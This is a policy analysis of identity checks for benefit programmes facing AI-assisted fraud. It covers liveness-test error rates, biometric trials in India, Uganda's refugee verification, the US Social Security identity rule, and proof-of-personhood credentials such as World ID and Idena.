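| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents or people rejected |
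|---|---|---|
| Document system 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document system 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |
| Active liveness system 2 | 0% | About 6% |
| Active liveness system 5 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Passive liveness system 9 | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

Document system 4 accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of fraudulent ones, so a forger was more likely to pass than an honest applicant. Passive liveness system 9, from Paravision, shows that a check can be both fairly secure and easy for real people to pass.

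### AI-made faces and documents

These tests are weak evidence about the newest forgeries. They did not explicitly target AI-generated documents and deepfakes until the department expanded them in September 2026, according to Kimery (2026) in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. A system that detects a printed photo held up to a camera may not detect a generated video.

Companies that sell identity checks publish much of the evidence on attempts to fool those checks. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) cites one of them, Entrust, whose deepfake detections rose 165% in a year. More attacks could explain this rise, but so could better detection or more customers. The figure also leaves out the deepfakes that Entrust missed, which are the ones that would cost a benefit programme money.

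There is better evidence that false accounts get through, though not that AI was responsible. Cruz Cain's testimony describes a GSA contract document from May 2025 about suspicious accounts that had passed Login.gov's IAL2 check. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated all the accounts and found signs of fraud. The team expected attempts to become much more sophisticated and wanted another layer of verification. The testimony doesn't give the number of accounts or any money lost. It describes Login.gov's process as non-biometric, so this was not a failure of face matching.

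Fraudsters may also need fake faces less than the attention to deepfakes suggests. Singal (2026) reports in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* that Socure, another company that sells identity checks, found offenders using genuine identities to get past traditional checks.

One promising way to rely less on pictures is to accept mobile driver's licences, which are digital licences that the issuing state signs cryptographically. Software can verify the signature exactly, and an image generator can't produce a valid one. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov began to accept these licences in September 2026. Mobile licences don't help applicants whose state doesn't issue them or whose phone is too old, and a programme that also accepts photographed cards is still exposed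 to forged ones.

### When few applicants are false

As with student aid screening, a check's value depends partly on how common fraud is. Suppose 100,000 people apply, and a check stops 95% of false applicants and 3% of real ones:

| Share of applicants who are false | False applicants stopped | Real applicants stopped | Real people stopped per false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,750 | 2,850 | 0.6 |
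| 0.5% | 475 | 2,985 | 6.3 |

When fraud is ten times rarer, a check with the same accuracy stops about the same number of real people but only a tenth as many false applicants. Below a fraud rate of about 3%, most of the applicants it stops are real people.

A wrongful rejection rate of 3% is also optimistic for a whole remote check. At 10.5%, the best rate in the GSA study, the programme with 0.5% fraud would stop about 10,400 real people to catch its 475 false ones. Most of those it stopped would be false only if its wrongful rejection rate were below about 0.5%.

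A programme with little fraud can do better by checking only the riskiest applications, as the Education Department now does with student aid. Suppose a first screen picks out 5,000 of the 100,000 applications, including half of the 500 false ones. The full check then stops about 238 false applicants and 143 real ones. Compared with checking everyone, this catches half as many false applicants but stops 95% fewer real ones. It only works if the first screen is good at finding false applications, since 5,000 picked at random would include only about 25 false ones.

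The programme should also treat a failed check as a reason to look more closely rather than as proof of fraud, because refusing everyone who fails would be a serious mistake when six out of seven of them are real people.

### What happens after the check

Even a perfect remote check covers only the few minutes it takes, so it can't show who takes part afterwards. Someone who rents out their identity can pass the check and then give the password to an operator, whose AI agent takes part from then on.

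The check can't establish consent either. NIST describes someone who sends their identity documents to a fraudster posing as an employer. The victim might even complete the selfie, thinking it was part of a job application. The standard requires services to notify people after a successful check, which gives a victim a chance to object, but a person who rents out their identity has no reason to object.

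A programme could repeat the face check every week. This would make identities more expensive to rent, because the owner would have to appear for each check. But the owner could still look into the camera and then leave the work to an agent. Repeated checks would also wrongly reject more people. If each check independently had a 3% chance of rejecting a real person, about 37% of honest students would be rejected at least once in a 15-week course.

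The alternative is to monitor what people do between checks, for example by comparing locations and devices or matching records across agencies. Biometric Update's *AI fraud fuels debate over continuous identity verification* describes a congressional hearing in July 2026 on how far the government should take such monitoring. The concern is that a system built to catch false claimants would also track everyone else. It could also mistake a real claimant's form-filling agent for one run by an operator.

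### Arguments for and against stronger checks

The main argument for stronger checks is that personal details are no longer secret. Cruz Cain says data breaches have exposed the details of millions of Americans, and GAO advises agencies to assume criminals have them and to verify identity before paying. The pandemic losses support this advice, since fraudsters used stolen details and states recovered only a few per cent of the money. A live face check would have required fraudsters to do more than enter stolen data.

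Some supporters of identity checks greatly overstate the savings. Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) reports a claim that checks on federal payments could save a trillion dollars a year, but says the forecast lacks evidence. Identity checks can't recover money lost to honest mistakes or to real people who lie about their income.

The most serious objection to remote identity checks is that they wrongly exclude people. The GSA study shows that the problem is large even for people who have an ID and a suitable phone, and it is probably worse for those who don't. The NIST standard lists others who may need help, including older and homeless people, people with disabilities and victims of identity theft. Alternatives to online checks can also disappear. Nextgov reports that in March 2025 the Social Security Administration announced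 that people applying by phone would have to verify their identity online or in person, while it was losing staff and closing offices.

This objection applies more to bad products than to remote checks in general. Choosing the best product in the GSA study over the worst would cut wrongful rejections by four-fifths. But the study doesn't name its vendors. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that a privacy document listed six companies, but not their results. Homeland Security also hid the names in its tests, so the public mostly hears about the systems that did well, from the companies that made them. The NIST standard now requires identity services to publish their test results, which should help if agencies enforce it.

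The secrecy is one reason to worry about private vendors, since an applicant rejected by a vendor's software can't take their claim to a competitor. The tax agency relies on ID.me to control access to its online services, and GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* recommends that the agency strengthen its oversight. Public systems can have problems too. According to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024), GSA's inspector general found in 2023 that the government's own Login.gov was not fully aligned with NIST's guidelines. By July 2026, GSA had fixed most of the problems GAO raised but still had no timetable for addressing technical faults that other agencies had reported.

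Remote checks also create new data for criminals to steal. A collection of licence photos and matching selfies would be more useful to a fraudster than a list of Social Security numbers, and people can't change their faces after a breach. A service can reduce this risk by keeping less data. In the GSA study, vendors had to delete all participants' data within 24 hours. But deletion makes it harder to investigate a suspicious application later or to detect the same face being used under several names.

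Most of these objections are weaker if the remote check isn't the only option. The NIST standard encourages services to offer trained staff to handle unusual cases, and to let somebody with a verified identity vouch for an applicant. A code sent by post requires neither a smartphone nor a face scan. It takes days, and a relative could intercept it, but an operator with 500 stolen identities would have to collect letters from 500 addresses.

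## In-person checks and biometric enrolment

If a programme requires a visit to a government office, the operator must send someone to an appointment for each false participant. Sending people to 500 appointments takes legwork, just as collecting letters from 500 addresses does. An AI agent can book the appointment and tell the stand-in what to say, but it can't attend in person. The cost of visits therefore keeps rising with the number of false participants, however cheap the software gets.

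Suppose a visit takes two hours and a stand-in charges $15 an hour. One visit adds $30 to the cost of a false claimant, and weekly visits for 16 weeks add $480. Neither amount would deter many people from stealing an unemployment benefit worth about $7,800. The risk of arrest is a bigger deterrent, because a clerk can call the police while the stand-in is still at the counter, and a stand-in who gets arrested can name whoever sent them. In the earlier formula, a visit probably raises the expected penalty q·L by more than it raises the cost c.

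### One visit or many

A visit at enrolment shows only that somebody turned up once. The same person could come back the next day with another name and document, a weakness Douceur identified in identity tests held at different times. Biometric enrolment makes this harder because an official records the applicant's fingerprints, irises or face, and software searches for a match among everyone already enrolled.

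This search is a form of deduplication, and it needs far more accurate software than identity proofing, which compares one person with one record. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons, the limit NIST sets for remote face matching. Anyone joining a programme with a million members would then falsely match about 100 of them. At one false match per billion comparisons, enrolling a million people would produce about 500 false matches, which staff could investigate by hand. This is why large programmes often take all ten fingerprints or add an iris scan. Deduplication doesn't establish anyone's name, and some newer credentials try to deduplicate people while hiding their names.

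A check at each payment can stop payments to people who have died or moved away, and it makes it harder for an official to collect money for somebody who isn't there. Like repeated face checks, it also gives real people more chances to be wrongly rejected. If 2% of fingerprint scans failed, and always for the same people, perhaps labourers with worn fingertips, those people would get nothing all year.

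### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The strongest evidence for checks at payment comes from the southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied two programmes there. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small pensions to groups such as widows and elderly or disabled people.

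Local officials recorded who had worked, which let them claim wages for people who hadn't. Some of these people didn't exist, while others, whom the paper calls "quasi-ghosts", were real but received neither the work nor the money.

A trial in an area of some 19 million people used a lottery to choose which subdistricts got a new payment system first. It compared 112 that got the system early with 45 that waited about two years. In the early group, staff took recipients' photographs and fingerprints and issued smartcards that stored them. To collect money, a recipient put the card into a reader in the village and scanned whichever of the ten fingers the reader selected at random. The reader compared the scan with the card and printed a receipt.

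The researchers then compared official payment records with what households said they had received. Workers' earnings from the programme rose 24%, while government spending on it did not change significantly. Leakage, the share of the money that never reached workers, was about 31% in the areas that waited and 18% in those with smartcards, a reduction of 41%.

The size of that reduction is uncertain. Households with job cards had an average of 1.9 each, so the researchers had to scale up the official payments per card, and the resulting estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). A simpler comparison using one card per household gave somewhat stronger evidence of a fall. Leakage fell only among people who had received a smartcard, which suggests that the fingerprint check was responsible, though this comparison was not randomised.

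The smartcards did not get rid of ghosts. About 11% of households in the work programme did not exist or had moved away for good, and the figure was about the same in both groups. After two years, only around half of payments went to people with smartcards. The state let everyone else collect money against a paper list, so an official could still collect for a ghost.

Most of the improvement came instead from a drop in quasi-ghosts, real households that reported receiving nothing even though official records showed payments to them. In the areas still waiting for Smartcards, these households held 26% of the job cards with official payments. Smartcards cut this share by about eight percentage points. Officials could no longer collect a cardholder's wages without the cardholder, and they seem to have responded by giving more people real work.

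Keeping the paper list was probably sensible, even though it was a loophole, because it let people whose fingerprints didn't scan still get paid. Muralidharan and colleagues found no group that lost out. Collecting wages took 22 minutes less on average, including for people without smartcards, because the payment point had moved closer. About 90% of workers preferred the new system, though 60% worried that the fingerprint reader wouldn't work.

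In the study area, the system cost about $4 million a year for the work programme and reduced leakage by an estimated $38.5 million. That money went to the workers the programme was meant to help instead of to corrupt officials, which is a large benefit, though it did not save the treasury money.

### Ration shops in Jharkhand

The same researchers found a much worse result in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied shops that sell subsidised food to poor households. In randomly chosen areas, the shops could serve a household only after one of its members scanned a fingerprint that matched their record in Aadhaar, the national identity system. The trial covered about 15 million recipients.

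The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage by itself. It slightly increased the time and money the average household spent collecting its food. Households that had not already registered an identity number with the programme received about 10% less.

The state later began using the fingerprint records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and cut new deliveries accordingly. Leakage then fell sharply, but so did the amount of food households received. At some point during the whole period, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits.

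The states differed partly because the theft worked differently in each. Claiming wages for a quasi-ghost requires the worker to be absent, so a fingerprint check makes this harder. But a shopkeeper who hands over four kilos of rice and records five has a real customer in the shop who can scan a finger, and the scan confirms the customer's identity but not the amount of rice they received.

The states also treated failed checks differently. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people without smartcards, accepting that some payments would go to ghost recipients, to avoid excluding real ones. In Jharkhand, recipients could lose their food if their identity number was missing from the system.

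Finally, the money that Andhra Pradesh's officials could no longer steal stayed in the programme and paid for more work. In Jharkhand, by contrast, some shopkeepers had probably already sold the grain the records showed in stock when the state cut deliveries, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers. A programme that recovers past losses from a dishonest provider needs a way to protect the people who depend on that provider.

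These trials took place before AI agents could have played a part, but they are still useful evidence about agents. A village official who invents a day's work on paper gains little from better software, and a fingerprint reader blocks the false claim whether a person or an agent wrote the record.

### Uganda's refugee count

Biometric checks can also lower a headcount without showing how much of the original count was false. Uganda hosts more refugees than any other African country, and in early 2018 it faced allegations that people running its refugee programme had inflated the numbers. From March to October, the government and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, asked every registered refugee to come to a verification site, where staff used photos, fingerprints and iris scans.

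Staff verified 1,092,213 of the 1,444,856 people on the register when the exercise began, or 76%. UNHCR (2018) gave the reasons below for the other 352,643. The figures for the urban correction and for people with no explanation come from subtracting its other numbers.

| Reason | People | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives did not know where they were | 158,533 | 45% |
| No explanation | 97,153 | 28% |
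| Correction after a separate urban count | 47,882 | 14% |
| Returned to their home country | 34,174 | 10% |
| Registered more than once | 9,481 | 3% |
| Died | 3,931 | 1% |
| Ugandan nationals | 1,489 | 0.4% |

The duplicates and the Ugandan nationals were the only entries that were clearly wrong from the start, and they make up about 3% of the gap. If everyone in the first three rows had also been invented, the share would be almost 90%. The true share is somewhere between these two figures.

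Some of the missing people were probably children whom families had registered repeatedly. Staff saw this happen during the exercise, and the old system did not take fingerprints from children under five. According to UNHCR, 40% of the absent people reported by relatives were aged 3 to 12. If that share applies to the first row and none of those children existed, they would explain about 18% of the gap. But many of the refugees were in young families, so many of the people who really had moved away would also be children.

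Staff also rejected some 35,000 people who had already been through verification elsewhere or were impersonating somebody else. In the last three days of verification at Bidibidi, a large settlement in the north, 418 people, most of them Ugandan nationals, presented genuine refugee documents that belonged to others, according to UNHCR (2018). Staff verified about 2,200 people there in those days, so roughly one in six of those who turned up was an impostor. Altogether, at least tens of thousands of entries were probably false.

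Other people missed the exercise. In Kampala, the capital, staff verified only 46% of the people they expected. Refugees in cities don't receive humanitarian aid, so some had little reason to spend a day in a queue. The government gave people two more months to come forward. By the end of the year, UNHCR counted about 1.19 million refugees and asylum-seekers, some 37,000 more than at the end of October. New arrivals at the earlier rate would account for about 16,000 of the increase, so many of the rest could be people who came forward late.

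The fall was also 9% in the Nakivale settlement but 58% in Imvepi, according to Daily Monitor's *We found inflated refugee numbers but we know why*, a piece compiled by two Ugandan ministers and a UNHCR representative. Imvepi mostly housed people from South Sudan, who had been arriving at up to 8,000 a day at the height of the emergency. The pattern fits both error and fraud, because when an office is overwhelmed, clerks make mistakes and false entries are easier to hide.

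The exercise cost $11 million, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *How Uganda and UNHCR failed refugees*. That is about $10 per person verified, or $31 per name removed. In October 2021, UNHCR announced another verification, of more than 1.5 million people (UNHCR, 2021).

### The Social Security rule

A rich country with good records can have the same problems. In March 2025, the US Social Security Administration planned to check people's identities online or in person when they claimed benefits or changed their bank details (Federal Register, 2026). The agency estimated that one version of the plan would send 75,000 to 85,000 people a week to its offices, according to CCD (2025), a coalition of disability groups.

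On March 26, the agency exempted some claims from the rule: those for disability benefits, Medicare and Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. The Social Security Administration (2025) explained that staff had several other chances to verify identity while deciding these claims. On April 12, two days before the rule was due to start, the agency agreed to take every kind of claim by phone, according to TheTaxBook's *SSA Gets Rid of its No Phone Policy* (2025). Software would screen phone claims, and only people whose claims looked suspicious would have to come in, Biometric Update reported.

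Of more than 110,000 phone claims, the software found two with a high probability of being fraudulent, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the screening had slowed retirement claims by 25%, partly because staff held each phone claim for three days. The agency then decided to change the policy. The true fraud rate may be higher, since the software may have missed some cases and the publicity may have deterred some fraudsters, but the result doesn't support a rule that sends every phone applicant to an office.

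In July 2025, the agency tried a narrower version that would have required callers to get a one-time PIN online before making routine requests, such as changing an address. In a filing, the agency estimated that this would lead to 3.4 million more office visits, according to Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025). After protests, the Social Security Administration's *Coming Soon* (2025) described the PIN as optional. Callers still need the PIN to change their bank details by phone. Without it, they have to make the change online or visit an office.

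In-person visits are much harder for some people than for others. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities warned that many people could not complete the online process and that the extra trips would especially burden people in rural areas. In Alaska, 15,000 people a year need a replacement Social Security card and often travel long distances at high cost to get one, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). The Social Security Administration has sent mobile teams to remote communities there and plans to let residents request cards online. Mobile teams still check people face to face, but the government pays for the travel, which is fairer to people who can't drive.

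### What a visit costs and saves

An in-person check saves money overall if checking a person costs less than the average loss prevented per check. That average is the share of applicants who are false, multiplied by the share of false applicants the check stops, multiplied by the loss each would have caused. The original Social Security plan is a useful example, but the result is only illustrative because part of the cost is a guess.

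The agency values the public's time at $32.66 an hour and puts the average office or phone wait at 38 minutes, according to a Federal Register notice. If travel and the interview bring the total to two hours, and the clerk's time costs $15, each visit would cost about $80. At 80,000 visits a week, the plan would cost about $330 million a year, most of it in claimants' time.

If two in 110,000 claims were fraudulent, those 4.2 million visits would catch about 76 false claims a year, even if no fraudster got past the clerk. Each false claim caught would have to save $4.4 million to justify the cost. If fraud were 100 times more common than the software found, each would have to save about $44,000, or 22 months of a $2,000 monthly benefit. The plan might then be worthwhile, but only if the fraud would otherwise have gone unnoticed for about that long.

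Biometric Update reports that the agency puts losses from fraudulent changes to bank details at more than $100 million a year. If a stricter check prevented $80 million of that, it would cover the cost of a million visits. It was therefore reasonable to keep the rule for bank details while dropping it for claims, provided that most people can use the PIN instead of visiting.

### What in-person checks miss

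An in-person check is only as reliable as the official who carries it out. A clerk who takes bribes can skip the fingerprint scan or record a failed one as a technical fault. The Daily Monitor reported that Uganda's government asked senior officials, including the commissioner for refugees, to step aside during an investigation. A UN audit found payments to "ghost" civil servants in the refugee programme, and scanning every refugee's irises would not have stopped those payments.

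Officials who lose money because of an identity check may also try to get rid of it. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its smartcards in 2013, after local officials passed on many more negative stories about them than positive ones. Muralidharan and colleagues report that their results, together with data on recipients' preferences, helped persuade the government to keep them. Complaints about failed fingerprint checks can also be true, as they were in Jharkhand, so a government needs to survey a random sample of recipients rather than rely on the loudest complaints.

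Paid stand-ins can get past a clerk if the programme has no earlier biometric record to compare them with. A stand-in enrolling under a stolen name then needs only a convincing document. Their fingerprints become the official ones for that name, so its real owner may later fail the check. Biometric enrolment would stop that stand-in from enrolling again under another name, but an operator can hire somebody else.

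In-person checks don't prevent identity rental either, since a student can enrol in person and still leave the coursework to an operator's AI agent. If students have to travel, a supervised exam would be better than a monthly fingerprint scan, because the person who turns up also has to know the material. It would still exclude some of the people online courses are meant to serve, such as a carer who can't leave home for an afternoon.

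## Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood aims to let each living person make one claim on a service without the service ever learning who they are. An office that takes fingerprints can also tell whether somebody has already enrolled, but it ends up with a file that links their fingerprints to their name.

Unlike identity proofing, proof of personhood shows only that an applicant is a person who hasn't claimed from the programme before. It replaces deduplication but not eligibility checks. A housing grant still depends on income and address, and is usually paid into a named bank account. Proof of personhood therefore suits programmes where little matters except the headcount, such as survey panels, prize draws and public consultations.

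### How a personhood credential works

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link a person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. Adler and Hitzig worked at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. The paper doesn't endorse World ID or any other system.

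Suppose a woman called Rosa wants a credential. In one version of the design, the steps are:

1. **Enrolment.** Rosa gives the issuer evidence that software can't produce by itself, such as a passport, or visits in person.
2. **Uniqueness check.** The issuer looks for an earlier enrolment with the same evidence. It can keep a list of used passport numbers without noting which credential each one led to.
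3. **Issue.** Rosa's phone creates a secret key, k, and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones, and k stays on the phone.
4. **A pseudonym for each service.** The phone computes n = H(k, service), where H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. It sends n with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The proof shows that k matches some key on the list and that n came from k, but not which key it was.
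5. **Detection of a second claim.** Rosa always produces the same n for the same service, so the service can refuse her second claim. Other services receive unrelated numbers. If the service's name includes a year, as in "heating grant 2027", she can claim once a year.
6. **Expiry and recovery.** The credential runs out after a while, which limits how long a thief or buyer can use it. Rosa also needs a way to replace it if she loses her phone.

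Replacing a lost key is awkward. A new key would produce a new n, so Rosa could claim a $500 grant on Monday, report her phone lost and claim again on Tuesday. The issuer could make her wait until the old key expires, which would be hard on someone who needs the money for food. Or it could keep an encrypted backup of k, so that her new phone produces the same n, but anyone who decrypted the backup could trace her.

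Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single institution. Someone who enrols with three issuers can then open three accounts on a social network, which does little harm if the aim is to stop one person from opening thousands. But a benefit that pays $500 per credential would pay that person $1,500. To prevent this, a benefit programme would have to accept credentials from only one issuer, or from several that enrol separate groups of people, such as states that each enrol only their own residents.

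### Four ways to establish uniqueness

Most of the cryptography is the same however the issuer decides that Rosa is new. The methods for deciding that are very different:

| Method | Examples | Who needs to be honest | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | World ID | The issuer and whoever makes the scanners | A hacked scanner can enrol people who don't exist |
| Simultaneous meetings | Pseudonym parties, Encointer | The organisers at each site | Organisers can hand out extras; some people can't attend |
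| Vouching | BrightID, Proof of Humanity | Existing members | People with two circles of friends; false members who vouch for more |
| Government documents | British Columbia's Person Credential | The government | Second passports; people without papers |

World ID uses a device called the Orb to photograph a person's irises. Software turns the picture into an iris code and compares it with earlier codes. Nearly everyone has a usable iris, including people without documents, but the system relies heavily on the Orb. The project's own white paper, quoted in *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), says the Orb "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors."

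Pseudonym parties, an idea from the computer scientist Bryan Ford, need no biometric records. Everyone in a region goes to a meeting at the same time, and each person receives one credential on the way out. Because nobody can be in two places at once, this avoids the weakness that Douceur found in tests held at different times. Encointer, a project for local digital currencies, applies the same principle to small groups.

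A country with 50 million adults would need 100,000 sites if 500 people attended each meeting. If the organisers at 1% of the sites each handed out 50 extra credentials, there would be 50,000 false participants, or 0.1% of the total. That is a good result for a system without a central database, but the meetings would exclude nurses on shift and people who can't leave their beds.

In a vouching network, members confirm that they know a newcomer. BrightID analyses the resulting web of connections for signs that one person controls several accounts. Adler and colleagues think vouching is good at showing that somebody exists but can struggle to show that they haven't joined already, because a person's colleagues and cousins might each vouch for a different account. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) review such approaches in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*

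To join Proof of Humanity, an applicant posts a video and a deposit, and one existing member vouches for them. Any member can challenge the application for several days afterward, and wins the deposit if an online court finds a violation. This pays people to look for false members, but applicants need money to spare.

Credentials based on government documents would be the easiest to introduce, because governments have already done most of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed, so a phone can confirm that the passport is genuine without relying on a photograph. But a dual national may have two passports, and about 850 million people have no official identity document. A dishonest government could also invent citizens.

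Designers can combine these methods. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) pairs a credential from an authority with credentials that people issue to each other after real-world contact. The peer-issued credentials add evidence of reputation, while the authority remains responsible for uniqueness.

### What happened when people could earn money

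The best evidence on paying people for verified personhood comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that launched in August 2019. It aimed to give every verified person an equal reward. To stay verified, members all took a test at the same time, every one to three weeks, in which they had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. In each puzzle, they had to find the order in which some photographs told a story. One person could manage two accounts in that time, or very occasionally three.

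According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, bots failed to create false accounts on Idena between its launch and May 2022. Today's AI models would probably do much better at Idena's puzzles. But even though Idena did what a proof-of-personhood system is supposed to do at the time, a few operators still ended up with much of the money.

Operators on Idena paid people to solve the puzzles and kept the secret keys, which gave the operators control of the rewards. One operator in Russia told the Idena team in December 2020 that they had more than 500 people, and another in Indonesia later had over 1,400 accounts. The median reward was $14 a session. Half an hour of work at Russia's median wage of $2.18 an hour cost $1.09, so an operator could keep nearly $13, or 91 cents when the reward fell to $2.

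In March 2021, Idena let accounts join together in official pools. The researchers later examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. All of them showed signs that the operator held the members' keys, such as accounts that acted simultaneously or passed their rewards to one wallet. Payments between the pools suggested that they belonged to 23 operators. The table shows the position in May 2022, with the last two rows included in the second:

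| Group | Share of accounts | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| People running a single account | 27% | 18% |
| Pools of more than 15 accounts | 61% | 70% |
| The 23 operators | At least 40% | About 48% |
| The three largest operators | About 19% | About 24% |

The network had about 15,000 accounts that month, so the 23 operators had an average of roughly 260 each.

Public transaction records don't show what operators and members agreed in private. The researchers call most of the hired members "puppets", partly because nobody complained publicly about broken agreements, which is fairly weak evidence. Some may have known exactly what they were selling. Whether they knew hardly matters for a headcount, since one operator collected hundreds of rewards either way. Personhood checks weren't the only cause of the concentration, because pools also made large operators more profitable by letting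 them run one computer instead of hundreds. Two of the three researchers own Idena's currency, and one of them founded the project, though their findings are unflattering to its original design.

World ID has faced a cruder problem, the reported sale of verified accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite press reports from 2023 that sellers on Chinese social media were offering accounts from countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, and an allegation that the price was at one point $30. Nobody has published a reliable count of the sales. In the paid survey example, an AI agent earned $1.45 per survey after costs, so an operator who bought a verified account for $30 would recover the money after 21 surveys.

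Cryptocurrency projects often give existing users new tokens, with a share for each qualifying account. Without a personhood check, an operator with 1,000 accounts may collect 1,000 shares. In the earlier model of a fixed pool, operators kept adding names until each share fell to the cost of one more name. If every name required a $30 credential, the share couldn't fall below $30, but it could fall to a few cents if accounts were almost free.

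Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has a subtler incentive. It has distributed matching money through a formula called quadratic funding, which favours projects with many small donors. If donors give c₁, c₂ and so on, the basic formula gives the project a match of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)² − (c₁ + c₂ + …)

A single donor who gives $100 gets no match, because (√100)² − 100 = 0. If the same donor splits the money between 100 accounts at $1 each, the match is 100² − 100 = $9,900, or $100 for each of the 99 extra names. If each extra name required a $30 credential, the split would still be profitable. But the matching fund is limited, and if it could pay only a tenth of what the formula gives, each extra name would bring in $10 and the split would lose money.

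A credential can therefore stop invented people and duplicates, but it can't stop people from renting or selling their own. Someone making a fraudulent claim then has to pay a real person for the use of their name instead of inventing one.

### Making credentials harder to rent

One way to discourage people from renting out their credentials is to check regularly that the owner still has the credential. If 10 million people each spent half an hour a month on a check, and their time was worth $15 an hour, the checks would cost them $900 million a year. An operator renting identities from people with the same wage would pay an extra $90 a year for each one, or about $13 at the Russian wage. Neither amount would deter an operator from claiming a benefit worth $1,000 a year. If 1% of credentials were rented, 99 honest people would have to complete the checks for every rented credential. Idena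 had checks at least every three weeks, and people still rented out their identities.

Another approach is to make credentials risky to buy. Idena locked 20% of each account's rewards inside it, and anyone with the key could withdraw the money by closing the account. After 50 sessions at the median reward, the locked rewards came to $140. A seller who kept a copy of the key could take the $140 and destroy the account the day after selling it, so buyers had reason not to buy. Ohlhaver and colleagues credit such measures with discouraging sales, but operators hired people instead of buying accounts. A welfare programme could hardly copy this, since locking up $100 of a $500 payment would hurt the people it was meant to help.

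An issuer can get a similar effect by letting the original owner cancel a credential and get a new one. This helps people whose credential was stolen or taken by force, and a buyer can never be sure of keeping a purchased one. World ID planned to offer such replacements but, to the researchers' knowledge, had not done so by December 2023.

Penalties work well on people who have something to lose. Someone who would forfeit a $500 monthly benefit is unlikely to rent out their credential for $30, but people who live abroad or don't qualify for the benefit have no such reason to refuse. Accepting only local residents' credentials excludes many of the cheapest sellers. But a ban may also punish a victim. One Idena operator in Egypt shared pictures of children working on the puzzles, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

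Punishing the operators would be fairer, but the credential's privacy makes them harder to find. Each of an operator's 500 claimants has an unrelated pseudonym, so the programme has to look for shared devices or bank accounts. The Idena researchers could trace operators only because every payment was public, and no welfare programme should make its payments public.

Idena's most successful defence was to count each pool as one voter. People with a single account held 27% of accounts in May 2022 but about 89% of the votes, which they used to change how the network paid rewards. The pools had identified themselves in return for lower running costs, but a fraudster claiming benefits wouldn't. A programme that instead guessed which claimants belonged together might treat 60 residents of a care home as one operator.

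### Agents that act for real people

Rosa might have an honest reason to have an AI agent apply for her grant. At present, such an agent often logs in as if it were Rosa, so the programme can't tell whether it is dealing with Rosa, her agent or a fraudster's agent.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents stop impersonating their users and instead prove that they have permission to act for them. The permission could be narrow, letting Rosa's agent complete one form by Friday, for example, but not change her bank details. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could also show that it acts for a real person without naming that person. If Rosa sent ten agents, all ten would use her one pseudonym for the service, so the programme would still count one claimant. It could then stop treating automation as a sign of fraud.

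South expects that people will face thousands of permission requests and approve many of them without reading. An agent may also pass part of the job to other agents, which makes it easy to lose track of what Rosa originally allowed. Technical standards are at an early stage, at least for agents that use blockchains. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 13 such standards for the Ethereum network were final.

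In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that AI agents be legally required to act through a new kind of company, owned by identifiable people. An agent would need the company's digital certificate to make a contract or spend the company's money. This would help a court find somebody responsible when an agent causes harm. The proposal seems excessive for a grant application, and it gives up the anonymity that a personhood credential is meant to protect.

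All of these proposals have trouble with rented identities. Rosa can give permission to an agent that helps her, or to one whose operator pays her $30 and keeps the grant. The digital record may look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the programme would have to find out who received the money.

### World ID, privacy and the power of issuers

Privacy regulators in several countries have objected to World ID. In December 2024, a Bavarian regulator ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to erase iris codes collected since July 2023 if it still used them to check new applicants, according to the EDPB (2025), the board that coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. World appealed, seeking a ruling on whether its methods count as anonymisation under EU law, Euronews (2024) reported. According to Biometric Update, World's chief privacy officer said that the decision concerned an old database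 and that the system now splits each code into three pieces.

Splitting the code makes a theft less damaging, but the system still has to compare new applicants with old ones, which conflicts with the right to erasure. If Rosa has her iris code fully deleted, she can return to an Orb as a new person and get a second credential. An issuer could wait until her credential expires to delete her code, but it would then keep her data after she asked for its deletion.

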